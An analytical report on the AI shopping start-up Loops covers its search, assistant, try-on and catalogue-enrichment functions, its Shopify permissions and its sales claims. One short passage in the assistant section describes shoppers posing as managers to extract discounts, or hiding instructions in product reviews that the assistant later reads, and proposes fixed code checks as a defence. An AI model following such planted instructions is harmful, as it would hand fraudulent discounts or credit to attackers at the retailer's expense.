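| Product A: "Warm waterproof dog jacket for rainy days" | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Product B: "Insulated commuter parka" | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |

For the parka, the numerator is 3×4 + 4×2 + 0×0 = 20. The request's vector has length 5 and the parka's has length about 4.47, so the cosine is 20 / (5 × 4.47), or about 0.89.

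Many shops combine this with keyword search. A simple way is to give each product a score for both and take a weighted average:

score = 0.4 × keyword match + 0.6 × meaning match

| Product | Keyword match | Meaning match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the dog jacket | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 |
| B, the parka | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62 |

The parka wins, although keyword search alone would have put the dog jacket first. The result depends on the weights, which are invented here. If the two scores counted equally, the dog jacket would win by 0.60 to 0.55. The parka wins only if meaning gets more than about 54% of the weight. Someone has to choose the weights for each shop, ideally by testing them on real searches, and Loops's staff may do this when they set up the software.

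A filter for adult clothing would solve the problem more directly by removing the dog jacket altogether. The filter only works if the catalogue records who each jacket is for, which is another reason to fix the product data first.

#### Why keep keywords at all?

Loops says its search doesn't rely on keywords. Dropping them completely would probably be a mistake, since keyword search is very good at finding exact names. A shopper who enters a brand or model number may have no use for a similar product.

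*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) compared five families of embedding models with BM25, a standard keyword method, on short Chinese texts. BM25 did better when the request centred on a particular name, but the embedding models did better on more abstract requests, with a gap of 66% on requests with complex conditions. The shopper's sentence about a rainy commute is closer to the abstract requests. Shop listings differ from the texts in this test, so the gap may not be the same size, but the pattern fits how the two methods work.

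Embeddings also have a limited capacity. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, found that easy requests didn't benefit from vectors longer than 32 numbers, while the hardest tenth of requests needed 256. It attributed 40.2% of the 500 failed searches it analyzed to vectors that were too short to capture which products suited which requests. Longer vectors can fix this kind of failure, but they take more memory and computing.

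#### Price, size and stock

Some parts of the request are strict requirements. If the limit is $150, a $180 jacket is unacceptable however warm it is. Embeddings handle such requirements poorly. *NumColBERT* (2026) describes earlier findings that embedding search has only a limited ability to compare numbers. It represents "under $150" and "over $150" similarly because nearly all of the text is the same.

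A search by meaning can also fail when a request excludes something. *CoDeR* (2026) explains that this happens because the products to avoid are on the same topic as the ones to find. A shopper who asks for a jacket "without down" may well see a page of down jackets.

The usual solution is to split the request. A language model picks out the firm conditions, such as price below 150, size M and in stock, and writes them in a form that a database can check. The database removes everything that fails, and the system ranks only what remains. Loops says that shoppers don't need filters, which presumably means that they don't have to tick boxes themselves. The software probably still applies filters internally.

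"Waterproof" is harder to handle. As a firm condition, it would remove every jacket with a blank waterproofing field, including the parka if enrichment had missed the clues in its description. If a filter checks three attributes and each is right 85% of the time, only 61% of suitable products will have all three right (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The real figure should be somewhat higher, because mistakes probably cluster in the messiest listings. A sensible compromise is to make price, size and stock firm conditions, and to keep products with a blank waterproofing field in the list but rank them lower.

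Prices and stock also change much faster than the rest of the catalogue. Amazon plans to process new products daily or weekly and the whole catalogue once a month, which is fine for details like a jacket's material but too slow for stock. If a shop copies its prices into the search system every night and a sale ends at noon, shoppers will see the wrong price for the rest of the day, so the parka might appear at $139 in the results and $179 at the checkout.

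To avoid this, the software can look up the current price and stock in the shop's own system just before it shows the results. Loops's app should be able to do this on Shopify because, according to its Shopify listing, it has access to products, inventory, discounts and price rules. Whether the app looks up this data each time or keeps a copy isn't public.

### The shopping assistant

The shopper opens the parka's page and asks whether it will keep them dry on a half-hour bike ride, and whether a medium will fit over a thick jumper. A language model could produce a fluent answer from its general knowledge of parkas, but it might be wrong about this one. Shopping assistants therefore usually look up the facts first, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. It works roughly like this:

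1. The software works out what kind of message it is. Here it is a product question in two parts, one about rain and one about size.
2. It fetches the parka's record, the brand's size chart and perhaps some customer reviews.
3. It gives these to a language model, with the instruction to answer only from them.
4. It checks the draft against the shop's rules and either sends it or passes the conversation to a member of staff.

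Microsoft's *How preezie’s AI shopping assistant is reshaping Blue Bungalow’s online store* (2025) describes a comparable assistant for an Australian fashion retailer. The assistant recommends and compares products, gives sizing advice and answers questions. The software company preezie built it with Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for connecting language models to other programs, and the search engine Elasticsearch. As is typical, the language model writes the replies and a fairly ordinary search engine finds the facts.

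Retrieval prevents some errors but not others. The software may fetch the record for last year's parka, which had a different membrane. The record may be right but incomplete, and the model may fill the gap with something plausible. Or the record may contain an attribute invented during enrichment, and telling the model to stick to the record won't stop the assistant from repeating it.

Size is especially easy to get wrong. Say the shopper's chest measures 100 cm and the chart gives 100 cm for a medium jacket. A medium should fit if the chart describes the wearer's body, but it would be tight even over a T-shirt if the chart describes the jacket itself. Shops carry some brands that use one convention and some that use the other, and charts often don't make clear which applies. A person would sometimes have to guess too, but an experienced shop assistant would know which brands run small.

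The assistant needs a good rule for when to hand doubtful cases to a person. NVIDIA's *AI Shopping Assistants for Omnichannel Retail* advises retailers to tune this "escalation logic" along with the assistant's tone and expertise, set limits on what it can say, and try it in one part of the business first. Handing over too many conversations brings back the queue that the assistant was meant to shorten, while handing over too few leaves shoppers without the help they need, for example with a refund. A reasonable rule is to hand over when the search finds no relevant fact, when the shopper repeats a question, or when money is at stake.

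Loops has published one accuracy figure in this area. Pulse 2.0's *Loops AI*, an article about the a16z speedrun investment, reports the company's claim that its agents recognise a shopper's intent more than 99% of the time. Intent recognition usually means the first of the four steps, sorting a message into types such as a size question or a return. The software can get this step right and still give a wrong answer. In the example, it could correctly identify a size question and then recommend the wrong size.

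The catalogue is likely to cause more wrong answers than the software's recognition of questions. If the software recognises 99% of questions correctly and 93% of the facts it finds are right, about 92% of the answers will have a sound basis, before counting any mistakes by the language model. Raising the share of correct facts to 98% would add about five percentage points, while perfect question recognition would add less than one.

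According to the same article, the system uses several models. This is common because a small, fast model can sort messages while a larger one writes difficult replies. Loops hasn't said which models it uses.

#### What the assistant is allowed to do

Loops describes its products as agents, so they may take actions as well as answer questions. According to its Shopify listing, the app asks for permission to edit products, orders, returns, discounts and gift cards, and to read all orders from the past 60 days. Some of this access is necessary, since an assistant can't tell someone where their parcel is without seeing the order. But apps often ask for more permissions than they use, so the app may not do everything these permissions allow.

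Still, if a language model can create discounts, shoppers will try to talk it into one, and some will claim to be the manager. Others could hide instructions in a product review that the assistant later reads. The safest arrangement is for the model only to propose an action, and for ordinary code to check it against fixed rules, such as a maximum discount of 10%. Shoppers' messages can't affect that check, because the code doesn't take the conversation as input.

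### Virtual try-on

The shopper may now want to see the parka on themselves, so they upload a photo. Loops hasn't described its method for this step, but the common one for clothes starts with software finding the outline and pose of the shopper's body. The software then blanks out the clothes that the parka would cover, and an image-generating model fills the gap, using the shop's product photo of the parka as a guide.

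The result looks like a photograph, but it is a guess based on what the model has learned about how people in jackets generally look. The model can't get reliable body measurements from a single photo of the shopper, or the dimensions of a medium from the product photo, so it usually draws a parka that fits nicely, whichever size the shopper has in mind. It may also slim the waist, move a pocket or make the fabric hang better than it does in real life. These errors tend to be flattering because the models learn largely from professional photos of people in well-fitting clothes.

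The usual tests don't measure whether a model gets size right. Researchers typically take a photo of someone wearing a garment, blank the garment out, have the model put it back and measure how closely the result matches the original. But the clothes already fit in nearly all of these photos, so a model can score very well without having learned anything about size. A shop would learn more by photographing people in several sizes of the same jacket, including ones that are too small, and checking whether the software reproduces the bad fit.

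Loops doesn't appear to have published test results for its try-on. Until a retailer has test results, it would be wise to label the pictures as an impression of style and refer shoppers to the size chart for sizing. Try-on also benefits least from the knowledge graph because it depends mainly on good product photos, although a link to the garment's measurements could let the software warn a shopper that a medium may be tight.

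When the shopper decides to buy, the shop's own checkout handles the payment. Afterwards the assistant can take over again, for example if the parcel is late or the parka is too small.

### How the functions could improve each other

Loops argues that its functions help one another. As Ingham summarises the argument, better catalogue data improves search, search gives the assistant context, and conversations with customers "show where product information is weak".

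Outside evidence supports the first link well. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 10% of AliExpress's live traffic for a week, comparing it with the AI system the site already used. Search offered 37.2% more relevant filters, and shoppers used filters 15.6% more. A shop that starts with a poor catalogue might gain more, since AliExpress was already using AI. In sessions with filters, shoppers also clicked on products 3.3% more often, but that number is less reliable because the new system changed who used filters.

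The second link mostly passes information along. If the assistant has access to a search that mentions a rainy commute, it doesn't have to ask what the jacket is for. This gives shoppers the modest benefit of not having to repeat themselves.

The third link uses shoppers' questions to find gaps in the catalogue. Suppose 40 people ask in one month whether the parka has a hood. Software can group these questions and flag that the catalogue has no field for hoods. Once someone adds the information, the next shopper who searches for a hooded jacket will find the parka, and fewer people will need to ask. Salivio also says that shoppers' behaviour can reveal missing or weak product information.

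But a question only shows that a fact is missing and doesn't supply it. A model can check the photo for the hood, while the retailer has to ask the manufacturer how long the waterproofing lasts. If the software guesses instead, the loop can amplify the error. A jacket with an invented "waterproof" label will appear in more searches for rain gear and sell more, and a system that learns from sales may then rank it even higher. The error surfaces weeks later, when customers who got wet return the jacket. Return reasons would therefore be valuable data for the graph, and the Shopify app has access to returns.

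It isn't clear how much of this Loops automates. In a December 2025 Business Wire release, the company said its agents learn from brand data and user behaviour. a16z speedrun describes "hands-on deployment and continuous improvement", which suggests people do at least part of the work. That would be slower and more expensive but probably safer, since a person can phone the manufacturer to check.

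The feedback also misses products that shoppers don't see. A jacket with a nearly empty record may never appear in the results, so nobody asks about it and the system doesn't detect the problem. The worst records in the catalogue would then be the last to improve. A retailer can avoid this by regularly listing the products that almost nobody sees and checking their data first.

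## Is one system better for a retailer than several separate tools?

According to Salivio, Loops complains that many retailers buy search, a chatbot and virtual try-on from different companies, so each tool holds only part of the information about the shop's products and customers, and the retailer has to connect them. Zorluoğlu proposes a single system that covers the catalogue, the business and what the shopper is trying to do.

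Retailers can easily agree that tools work better when they share data, but Loops also needs them to accept that the best way to share data is to buy all the tools from one company.

### Counting the connections

If several tools exchange data directly, each pair that shares data needs its own link. The number of pairs among n tools is n × (n − 1) / 2, so five tools need up to ten links. If all five read from and write to one shared data store, they need only five.

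| Tools | Links if every pair exchanges data | Links to one shared store |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |

Links between separate tools cost money to maintain because they break, usually when one supplier changes its software. If each link took two days a year to repair, ten links would take 20 days and five would take 10. With Loops, the retailer would mainly have to keep its shop connected to Loops, and Loops would maintain the links between its own functions.

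But not all ten pairs of tools need to be connected. Virtual try-on and customer service, for example, rarely need each other's data. An ordinary clothes shop might need perhaps six connections, only one more than it would need with a shared data store.

Most shops already keep product data in a shared catalogue. Search, chat and try-on tools can all read from it, and an enrichment tool can write to it. The catalogue doesn't usually record what a particular shopper searched for, asked or complained about, so Loops has a stronger case for sharing shopper data than for sharing product data.

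### A failure that shared data could prevent

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a baby carrier because its buckle sometimes comes open. A shop that sells the carrier adds a notice to its helpdesk software. That afternoon, a customer asks the shop's shopping assistant for a carrier. The assistant comes from a different supplier and has no access to the helpdesk, so it recommends the recalled one. If both tools had used the same data, the notice could have prevented the recommendation.

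The shop could also have prevented this by taking the carrier off sale, since any tool that checks current stock would then stop recommending it. Shared data helps more before there is a recall. If nine customers have complained about the buckle, their complaints are recorded only in support conversations. A system with access to those could stop recommending the carrier until someone has looked into the complaints, although it would first have to spot the pattern.

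Most such failures are less dramatic. For example, a shopper returns a medium parka because it is too tight, and a week later the assistant suggests another medium from the same brand. Loops's own founding story doesn't illustrate this problem, since a standalone chatbot could have answered Zorluoğlu's message from Bali.

### What the retailer gives up

A company that makes only search software can put all its engineers on search. Loops has 21 employees for six functions, or three or four for each, even if none of them worked in sales. Loops could reply that general language models can now handle much of the difficult work, and that it can use the same models as its bigger competitors. That argument is good for chat and product descriptions but weaker for virtual try-on, where realistic sizing requires special data, and for ranking search results, which benefits from long records of shoppers'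 clicks.

Whether the loss of quality matters depends on how many shoppers use the search box and how many use the assistant. Suppose a specialist's search works for 80% of its users and the combined system's search works for 78%, but shared data raises the assistant's success rate from 60% to 70%.

| Shoppers who use the assistant | Successes lost in search | Successes gained in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
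| 100 | 18 | 10 |
| 300 | 14 | 30 |

With these invented numbers, the combined system is better if more than about one in six shoppers use the assistant. After a pilot, a retailer could use its own figures instead.

Reliability is also a trade-off. If each supplier's software is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, a shop with five independent suppliers would have at least one tool down about 2.5% of the time, but would almost never lose all five at once. With a single supplier, breakdowns are rarer but take out search, chat and customer service together. The difference is smaller in practice, because separate tools often run on the same cloud service or language model. Similarly, a false "waterproof" label in the shared knowledge graph affects every function that uses it.

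Loops said in December 2025 that brands could go live in under seven days, according to Business Wire. Leaving could take much longer, because the retailer would have to replace several functions at once. It might also lose its conversation history, the links in the knowledge graph and the settings Loops's staff had tuned. It would keep the enriched descriptions if Loops had written them into the shop's own catalogue.

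A retailer that can't easily leave is also in a weak position when the contract is up for renewal. Being tied to one supplier is riskier with a start-up, which may run out of money or sell itself to a company that closes the product. Before signing, the retailer should agree on which data it can take away and in what format. Keeping the shop's ordinary keyword search as a backup would also be sensible.

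### Sharing data between separate tools

Common standards make it cheaper to connect tools from different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard way for AI models to use outside tools and data. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) covers product data and purchases through AI agents. A supplier that supports a standard can build one connector instead of one for each partner.

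Small shops can already assemble a set of separate tools with WooCommerce, free software that turns a WordPress website into an online shop. WordPress's German plugin directory lists one plugin that publishes a shop's products in ACP format, one that offers virtual try-on and one that lets people buy through ChatGPT. None of the three had any reviews, so it is hard to know how well they work.

Some of these plugins use the shop's own database as the shared store. In a forum reply, the developer of a plugin with try-on and assistant modules says the assistant answers from the shop's product data, including sizes, sale prices and current stock levels. The developer also says the work is in the catalogue layer, not the model. Loops would presumably agree, but with this plugin the retailer could change assistants and keep the underlying product data. *Tukify*, another WooCommerce assistant, also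 leaves the catalogue in the shop's database, according to its developer. It still relies on outside models from companies such as Google and OpenAI, so it has to send them some product data and shoppers' messages.

Standards solve only some of the problems of connecting separate tools. A product feed carries prices and stock, but not a support manager's note about a buckle. Two tools can exchange a "water resistance" field but use different definitions of resistant. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, a retailer with five suppliers has to find out which of them caused it, while each has a reason to blame the others. A retailer using Loops has only one company to call, which may be the best reason for a shop without engineers to buy a single system.

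### Loops also sells the parts separately

Küstür reports that Loops sells its functions as modules, which answers some of the objections. A retailer could start with search, keep its specialist helpdesk and add more modules later if search did well. Buying separate modules would also make it easier for the retailer to leave Loops.

Selling modules separately weakens Zorluoğlu's claim that a retailer needs one system. If Loops's search works well with another company's helpdesk, the retailer can manage without the full set. If it doesn't, buying search alone isn't much of an option. A retailer that buys only search from Loops also adds another separate AI product, which is what the company warns against.

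Loops could make the more modest and much more believable claim that each module is useful alone and more useful with the others. The public examples only partly support this, because they involve closely related functions. Mavi uses search and shopping assistance, and A101 uses Loops to guide customers through the catalogue and assist them while they buy, according to Ingham. The October coverage doesn't name a retailer that uses all six functions, or compare retailers that use one module with those that use several.

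Small retailers probably have the most to gain from a single system, because they can't pay anyone to connect their tools. But Loops's Shopify app offers them little beyond search and chat, and most of the company's revenue seems to come from large retailers, which are more likely to have engineers and to want to keep their existing helpdesk software.

### What the Shopify app can see and change

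A system that does many jobs needs access to many parts of the shop. The Shopify listing for Loops's app shows which permissions the app requests but not what each one is for, so the reasons and risks below are inferences.

| The app can view or edit | Likely reason | What misuse or a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, including merging them | Recognise returning shoppers | Expose the customer list, or mix up two people's records |
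| Products and inventory | Find products and show their stock | Change or delete large parts of the catalogue |
| Orders, returns and deliveries | Answer "where is my parcel?" | Reveal addresses, or alter an order |
| Discounts, gift cards and price rules | Offer promotions in the chat | Create discounts or credit for a fraudster |
| The shop's theme, scripts and checkout page | Put the chat and search boxes on the site | Show shoppers a fake payment form |
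| Shoppers' location, IP address and browser | Choose a language and measure results | Track people without their knowledge |

The app also requests the store owner's name, email address, phone number and physical address, and permission to edit payment terms and the rules that check a shopping cart before payment. None of this suggests that Loops misuses its access, and some permissions may be for features it hasn't built yet.

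Still, if someone stole the app's access keys, they could do serious damage in every shop that had installed it. In August 2025, attackers used keys stolen from Drift, a sales chat tool, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Separate tools would limit the damage from any one theft, since a try-on tool doesn't need access to gift cards. But they would also give attackers more suppliers to target, and a small plugin developer may protect its keys less well than a funded company. A single supplier with narrow permissions could be safer than either a single supplier with broad permissions or several separate tools. Retailers should ask Loops which permissions each module uses and whether the app can work without the rest.

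Privacy law adds a complication. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, the company that decides how and why to use personal data is the "controller", and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor". Glood.AI, another supplier of AI to online shops, names the merchant as controller and itself as processor in its *Data Processing Agreement (DPA)*. The retailer therefore remains largely responsible for shoppers' data, even when the supplier's software does all the processing. The agreement also includes standard EU clauses for sending data to the United States. Loops has its headquarters there, so a European retailer would want similar terms from it.

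The GDPR also restricts companies from using data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, which limits how freely a shop can pool its data. A shopper may tell customer service why she is returning a maternity dress, and would be upset if the shopping assistant mentioned the reason a month later. Try-on photos are sensitive too. A well-designed system would keep some information out of the shared database or delete it quickly, even though Loops presents shared information as its product's main advantage.

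### Competitors have drawn the line in different places

Bloomreach, an American company that makes software for online retailers, also combines these functions. It sells a shopping assistant that works only with Bloomreach's own search. Bloomreach says in *Loomi shopping agent* that this helps the assistant understand the catalogue and follow the retailer's rules about which products to promote. Loops makes a very similar argument.

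But Bloomreach relies on partners for other functions. Its assistant takes customer reviews from Bazaarvoice and PowerReviews, and passes shoppers who need more help to Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service. Sierra receives the full transcript, so shoppers don't have to repeat themselves. If the handover works as advertised, it solves one of the main problems that Loops describes, with two suppliers instead of one. Bloomreach also planned to add WhatsApp and an MCP connection to outside AI services in the second half of 2026.

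The smaller company strut.fit combines a shopping assistant with virtual try-on and connects them to a shop's existing chat and search systems, according to its *Complete Customer Experience Platform*. Bloomreach, by contrast, treats search as the part that must come from the same supplier as the assistant.

Three bigger names approach the market from different directions:

- Algolia started with search and has added product recommendations and tools for building AI agents.
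- Salesforce sells online-shop software, customer-service software and AI agents that can work with both. It comes closest to Loops's idea, but its products mostly suit larger companies.
- Shopify already stores its merchants' catalogues and runs their checkouts. It offers them apps for search and chat, and AI that drafts product descriptions.

Shopify looks like Loops's most dangerous competitor for small merchants because it already has the shared data store. Loops has to persuade them to pay for something noticeably better than the tools that come with Shopify. They also have plenty of other choices, and the three similar apps that Shopify suggests beneath Loops's listing each have at least 390 reviews.

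Loops's backers have seen merit in specialists too. In *Shopping in 'God Mode' with AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz in March 2025, Zhao and Kim described start-ups that were each working on one step of shopping, such as Doji, which made virtual try-on, and Decagon, which made customer-support agents. They expected the steps to come together eventually, but in a personal assistant that worked for the shopper and removed the need to switch between shops' websites. Such an assistant would be a problem for any company whose main product runs on those websites.

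### When shopping starts in ChatGPT

More than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday 2026, as Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. On Cyber Monday, AI tools sent 91% more visits to American retail sites than the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, as Southern (2026) notes in *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic*. People who have already compared products elsewhere tend to arrive closer to a decision, so the higher rate doesn't show that AI persuaded anyone to buy.

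Someone who asks ChatGPT for a waterproof jacket and follows a link to one doesn't need the shop's search box to find it. Search and product discovery are two of Loops's six functions, and these visitors have done much of both before they arrive. They still browse the shop's website, though. In September, visitors from AI tools looked at 25% more pages per visit than others and stayed 73% longer, according to *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026). Some of them probably still use the shop's search or have a question about size.

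OpenAI has also started to compete with shops' own assistants. On 10 November 2026 it announced a service for businesses that want to reach ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, described in *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. Companies can manage the information about them in ChatGPT and see how people engage with them. Eligible online shops in the United States can also create a "Business Agent", which answers questions from the shop's product and policy information. Both parts are free at launch, according to *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* (Kanchwala, 2026). Loops charges for something similar, but it has some protection for now because most of its known customers are in Türkiye and the agents are limited to American businesses.

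Payment is moving more slowly. OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in autumn 2025 but soon changed course, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). It tried again on 13 November 2026 with a wallet that lets AI agents pay at shops once the user approves. The wallet is starting with American subscribers to the Pro plan, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). On Black Friday, agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic's figures. Retailers still need a good website of their own, even if more of the choosing happens elsewhere.

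Product enrichment could become more valuable as a result. Retailers can upload product feeds with prices and availability, which ChatGPT may use in its answers, according to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*. Google has long used similar feeds for its shopping results. If a shop's record doesn't mention that the parka is waterproof, an outside assistant may be less likely to suggest it for a rainy commute, even if the shop's own search is good.

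The benefit probably varies between retailers. Mavi sells clothes under its own brand, so AI services depend heavily on Mavi for details about those clothes. A supermarket that sells a well-known shampoo adds little by describing it better, because the manufacturer and dozens of other shops describe it too. For products like this, an assistant is more likely to choose between shops on price and delivery. Enrichment could also lose some of its value if the models behind ChatGPT and Google get better at filling in missing details from product photos and manufacturers' websites.

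A retailer doesn't need one system to give ChatGPT good product data, either. It could buy enrichment alone, from Loops or anyone else, and send out the result in a standard format. The conversations would then happen on OpenAI's service, and the retailer would see only what OpenAI chose to share. Loops could still improve the catalogue, but it would have fewer conversations to learn from.

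## Does it make shoppers buy more?

The main evidence that Loops raises sales comes from the Turkish supermarket chain A101. Citing a comparison that Loops published, Ingham reports that sessions (visits to the shop) involving Loops ended in a purchase about 83% more often than sessions in a "comparison segment". Loops called the result observational, meaning that it compared shoppers who used the tool with shoppers who didn't. A randomised test would assign the tool by chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

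Neither Ingham nor Salivio gives the dates of the comparison, the number of sessions, how Loops chose the comparison segment or the two conversion rates. Rises from 1% to 1.83% and from 3% to 5.49% are both 83% increases, but the first would bring about 8 more purchases per thousand sessions and the second about 25.

Luck could explain a gap this wide only if the comparison covered few sessions. With 1,000 sessions on each side, and 37 purchases against 20, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from 8% to more than 200%. A chain as big as A101 could easily supply far more sessions, so the bigger worry is what kind of shopper used the tool.

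### Which part of A101?

In the Turkish coverage, Haberport's *Türk girişimi Loops AI doğal dille alışverişi küreselleştiriyor* (2026) and Gün both identify the customer more specifically as A101 Ekstra, which mostly sells non-food goods such as electronics and furniture. Ekstra is one of four services that A101 has combined in a single app, according to Habertürk's *A101 dört hizmetini Tek Uygulama’da buluşturdu* (2026). If the 83% comes from Ekstra alone, it may not apply to groceries, because someone choosing a vacuum cleaner has more questions than someone reordering milk.

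Habertürk also reports that A101 has developed its own AI platform, ZekA101, to support the app, so Loops may not have been the only new technology affecting A101's online sales during the comparison.

Only some of A101's online visits involved Loops, so even if Loops caused the whole gap, total online sales would have risen by less than 83%. Suppose Loops users would otherwise have bought at the same rate as everyone else. If 5% of visits involved Loops, total purchases would rise by about 4%, and if 20% did, by about 17%.

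### How a useless tool can show an 85% gap

Shoppers who choose to use a search box or chat window may already be more likely to buy than those who don't. Statisticians call this selection. In the invented example below, the tool has no effect on anyone.

A shop gets 100,000 visits. Purposeful shoppers, who came to buy something, make 30,000 of them and buy in 6% of those visits. Browsers make the other 70,000 and buy in 1%. The purposeful shoppers use the tool in 40% of their visits, and the browsers in 12%.

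| | Purposeful shoppers | Browsers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with the tool | 12,000 | 8,400 | 20,400 |
| Purchases in those visits | 720 | 84 | 804 |
| Visits without the tool | 18,000 | 61,600 | 79,600 |
| Purchases in those visits | 1,080 | 616 | 1,696 |

The conversion rate is 3.94% with the tool (804 / 20,400) and 2.13% without it (1,696 / 79,600). The rate is 85% higher with the tool, even though each shopper was as likely to buy either way, because purposeful shoppers make 59% of the visits with the tool and only 23% of the visits without it.

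A tool that makes shoppers less likely to buy could also look good. The gap would still be 66% if this tool cut every user's chance of buying by a tenth, and it would be 103% if the tool raised that chance by a tenth. A retailer that sees only the gap can't tell whether the tool helps or hurts sales.

Besides selection, visit length could explain some of the link between using the assistant and buying, because longer visits give people more time to do both. Some shoppers also ask about delivery after they have decided to buy, so the chat didn't cause their decision.

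The 83% figure could also understate the effect of Loops. If people used the assistant mainly when they didn't know what they wanted, they might have been less likely than other shoppers to buy in the first place. This seems less likely for a product that includes the search box, since people who search usually have something in mind.

Loops may have reduced these problems through its choice of comparison segment, for example by picking shoppers who came from the same adverts or had bought before. But two people with identical shopping histories can still arrive with different intentions, which the shop's records don't show.

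### Mavi and Boyner

At the fashion company Mavi, customers can describe what they want by style, occasion or fit. In Haberport, Zorluoğlu gives the example of a shopper who wants a comfortable but smart shirt to wear with navy trousers to a business dinner that evening.

The October announcement gives no sales figure for Mavi. Haberport reports that Loops tested its technology on real customer traffic at Mavi, A101 Ekstra and the department-store chain Boyner, but gives no results for any of the three. Mavi may have started too recently to have a result, or may not want its sales data published.

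Loops has more than 70 customers and pilots and can choose which result to publicise, so it will naturally choose a good one. Its typical customer has therefore probably seen a smaller gap than A101, even before correcting for selection.

### The claims from December 2025

Loops made bolder claims ten months earlier, in a December 2025 press release. It reported up to 20 times more engagement, over 70% more sales per visitor and up to 40% growth in total sales at the brands using its system, but gave no method for any of these figures.

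"Engagement" could mean many things. If 0.5% of visitors used to send the shop a message and 10% now type something into a chat window, engagement has risen 20-fold, but sales may not have changed. "Up to" also means the reported figure was the best result, not the usual one.

The two sales figures are hard to reconcile. With steady traffic, 70% more sales per visitor would mean 70% more total sales, but the release puts total sales growth at no more than 40%. Visitor numbers might have fallen by 18%, or the figures might come from different brands. More likely, the 70% covers only visitors who talked to one of the company's agents, in which case it has the same selection problem as the A101 comparison.

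Growth in total sales also reflects everything else that changed at a shop, such as its advertising and prices. Consumer prices in Türkiye rose by about 31% in the year to November 2025, so if a Turkish shop's sales in lira grew by 40% over that year, they grew by only about 7% after inflation.

The 99% accuracy claimed in the release is for recognising shoppers' intent, and it doesn't show whether they buy more. By October 2026 Loops was more careful. It published one result from a named retailer and explained that the comparison wasn't randomised.

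### Credited sales and extra sales

a16z speedrun, an investor in Loops, says in its profile of the company that "Loops-powered experiences" have generated more than $10 million in sales across the company's customers. That averages about $143,000 for each of 70 customers and pilots. The profile doesn't give the period or explain which sales count.

Software companies usually credit their tool with an order if the shopper used it beforehand, perhaps within a set number of days. Suppose a shopper who already wants a particular coffee machine types its exact name into a search box run by Loops and orders it. Under such a rule, the whole order counts towards Loops's total, although the shop's old search box would have found the machine too. Once Loops runs a shop's search, every order that follows a search can be credited to it, so the total can grow very large without the shop selling anything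 more.

Several suppliers can also take credit for the same order. If the shopper clicked on an advert, opened an email and asked the assistant a question, three suppliers may each report the full sale.

Extra sales are those that would not have happened without the tool. If the tool raises its users' purchases by a proportion r, and order sizes stay the same, then:

extra sales = credited sales × r / (1 + r)

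| True rise in users' purchases | Extra sales within $10 million of credited sales |
|---|---|
| 83% | $4.5 million |
| 15% | $1.3 million |
| 3% | $0.3 million |
| None | $0 |

So even if the whole A101 gap were real and applied to every customer, less than half of the $10 million would be extra sales. At chains with many physical shops, such as A101 and Mavi, some of the extra online sales may also replace purchases the same people would have made in a shop.

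Other companies publish similar figures. iAdvize, which also sells an AI shopping assistant, advertises six times the conversion of "unassisted shoppers", a much larger claim than Loops's 83%. In *Beyond Average Revenue*, Gawronsky criticises the search company Algolia for advertising a 150% rise in the "sales contribution from search" at the clothing brand Lacoste without giving a sample size or explaining how it made the comparison. If only a small part of a shop's sales goes through search, that part can grow a lot while total sales barely change. Gawronsky's article appears on the website of Solenya, one of Algolia's competitors, but the objection is sound and also applies to Loops.

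### Randomised tests on a large shopping platform

Better evidence exists for generative AI in online retail, though not for Loops. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven randomised tests run between September 2023 and June 2024 on an unnamed shopping platform with hundreds of millions of buyers in more than 100 countries. One of the five researchers worked for the platform and two others were its consultants.

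In six of the tests, chance decided which customers got the AI version. In the other, which covered adverts, it decided which products did. The researchers had detailed sales data for five tests:

| Use of AI | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A message saying that no service was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +5% to +28% |
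| Rewriting and translating searches | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +0.1% to +5.7% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, if any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +0.4% to +3.8% |
| Marketing messages on phones | Human-written messages | 13.7 million customers | +1.6% | −4.8% to +8.0% |
| Titles for Google adverts | The sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5% | −12.3% to +3.3% |

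The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. The last two include zero, so those two tests found no clear effect on sales. The marketing messages did raise conversion by 3.0%. Only about 40% of the customers in that treatment group received AI-written messages, which would have diluted any effect. The researchers think the advert titles did badly because nobody had trained the model for advertising, so it left out words that shoppers often search for.

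For the remaining two tests, the platform supplied only its own summary results. An AI agent that contested customers' payment disputes raised the success rate by 15%, and live translation of service chats raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%. Neither result includes sales or a measure of statistical uncertainty.

#### The chatbot

The chatbot result is the most relevant to Loops's assistant, but the sample contained only people who had asked a pre-purchase question. Their conversion rate rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, an increase of 21.7%. They were a small minority of the platform's customers, so the effect on its total sales was far smaller.

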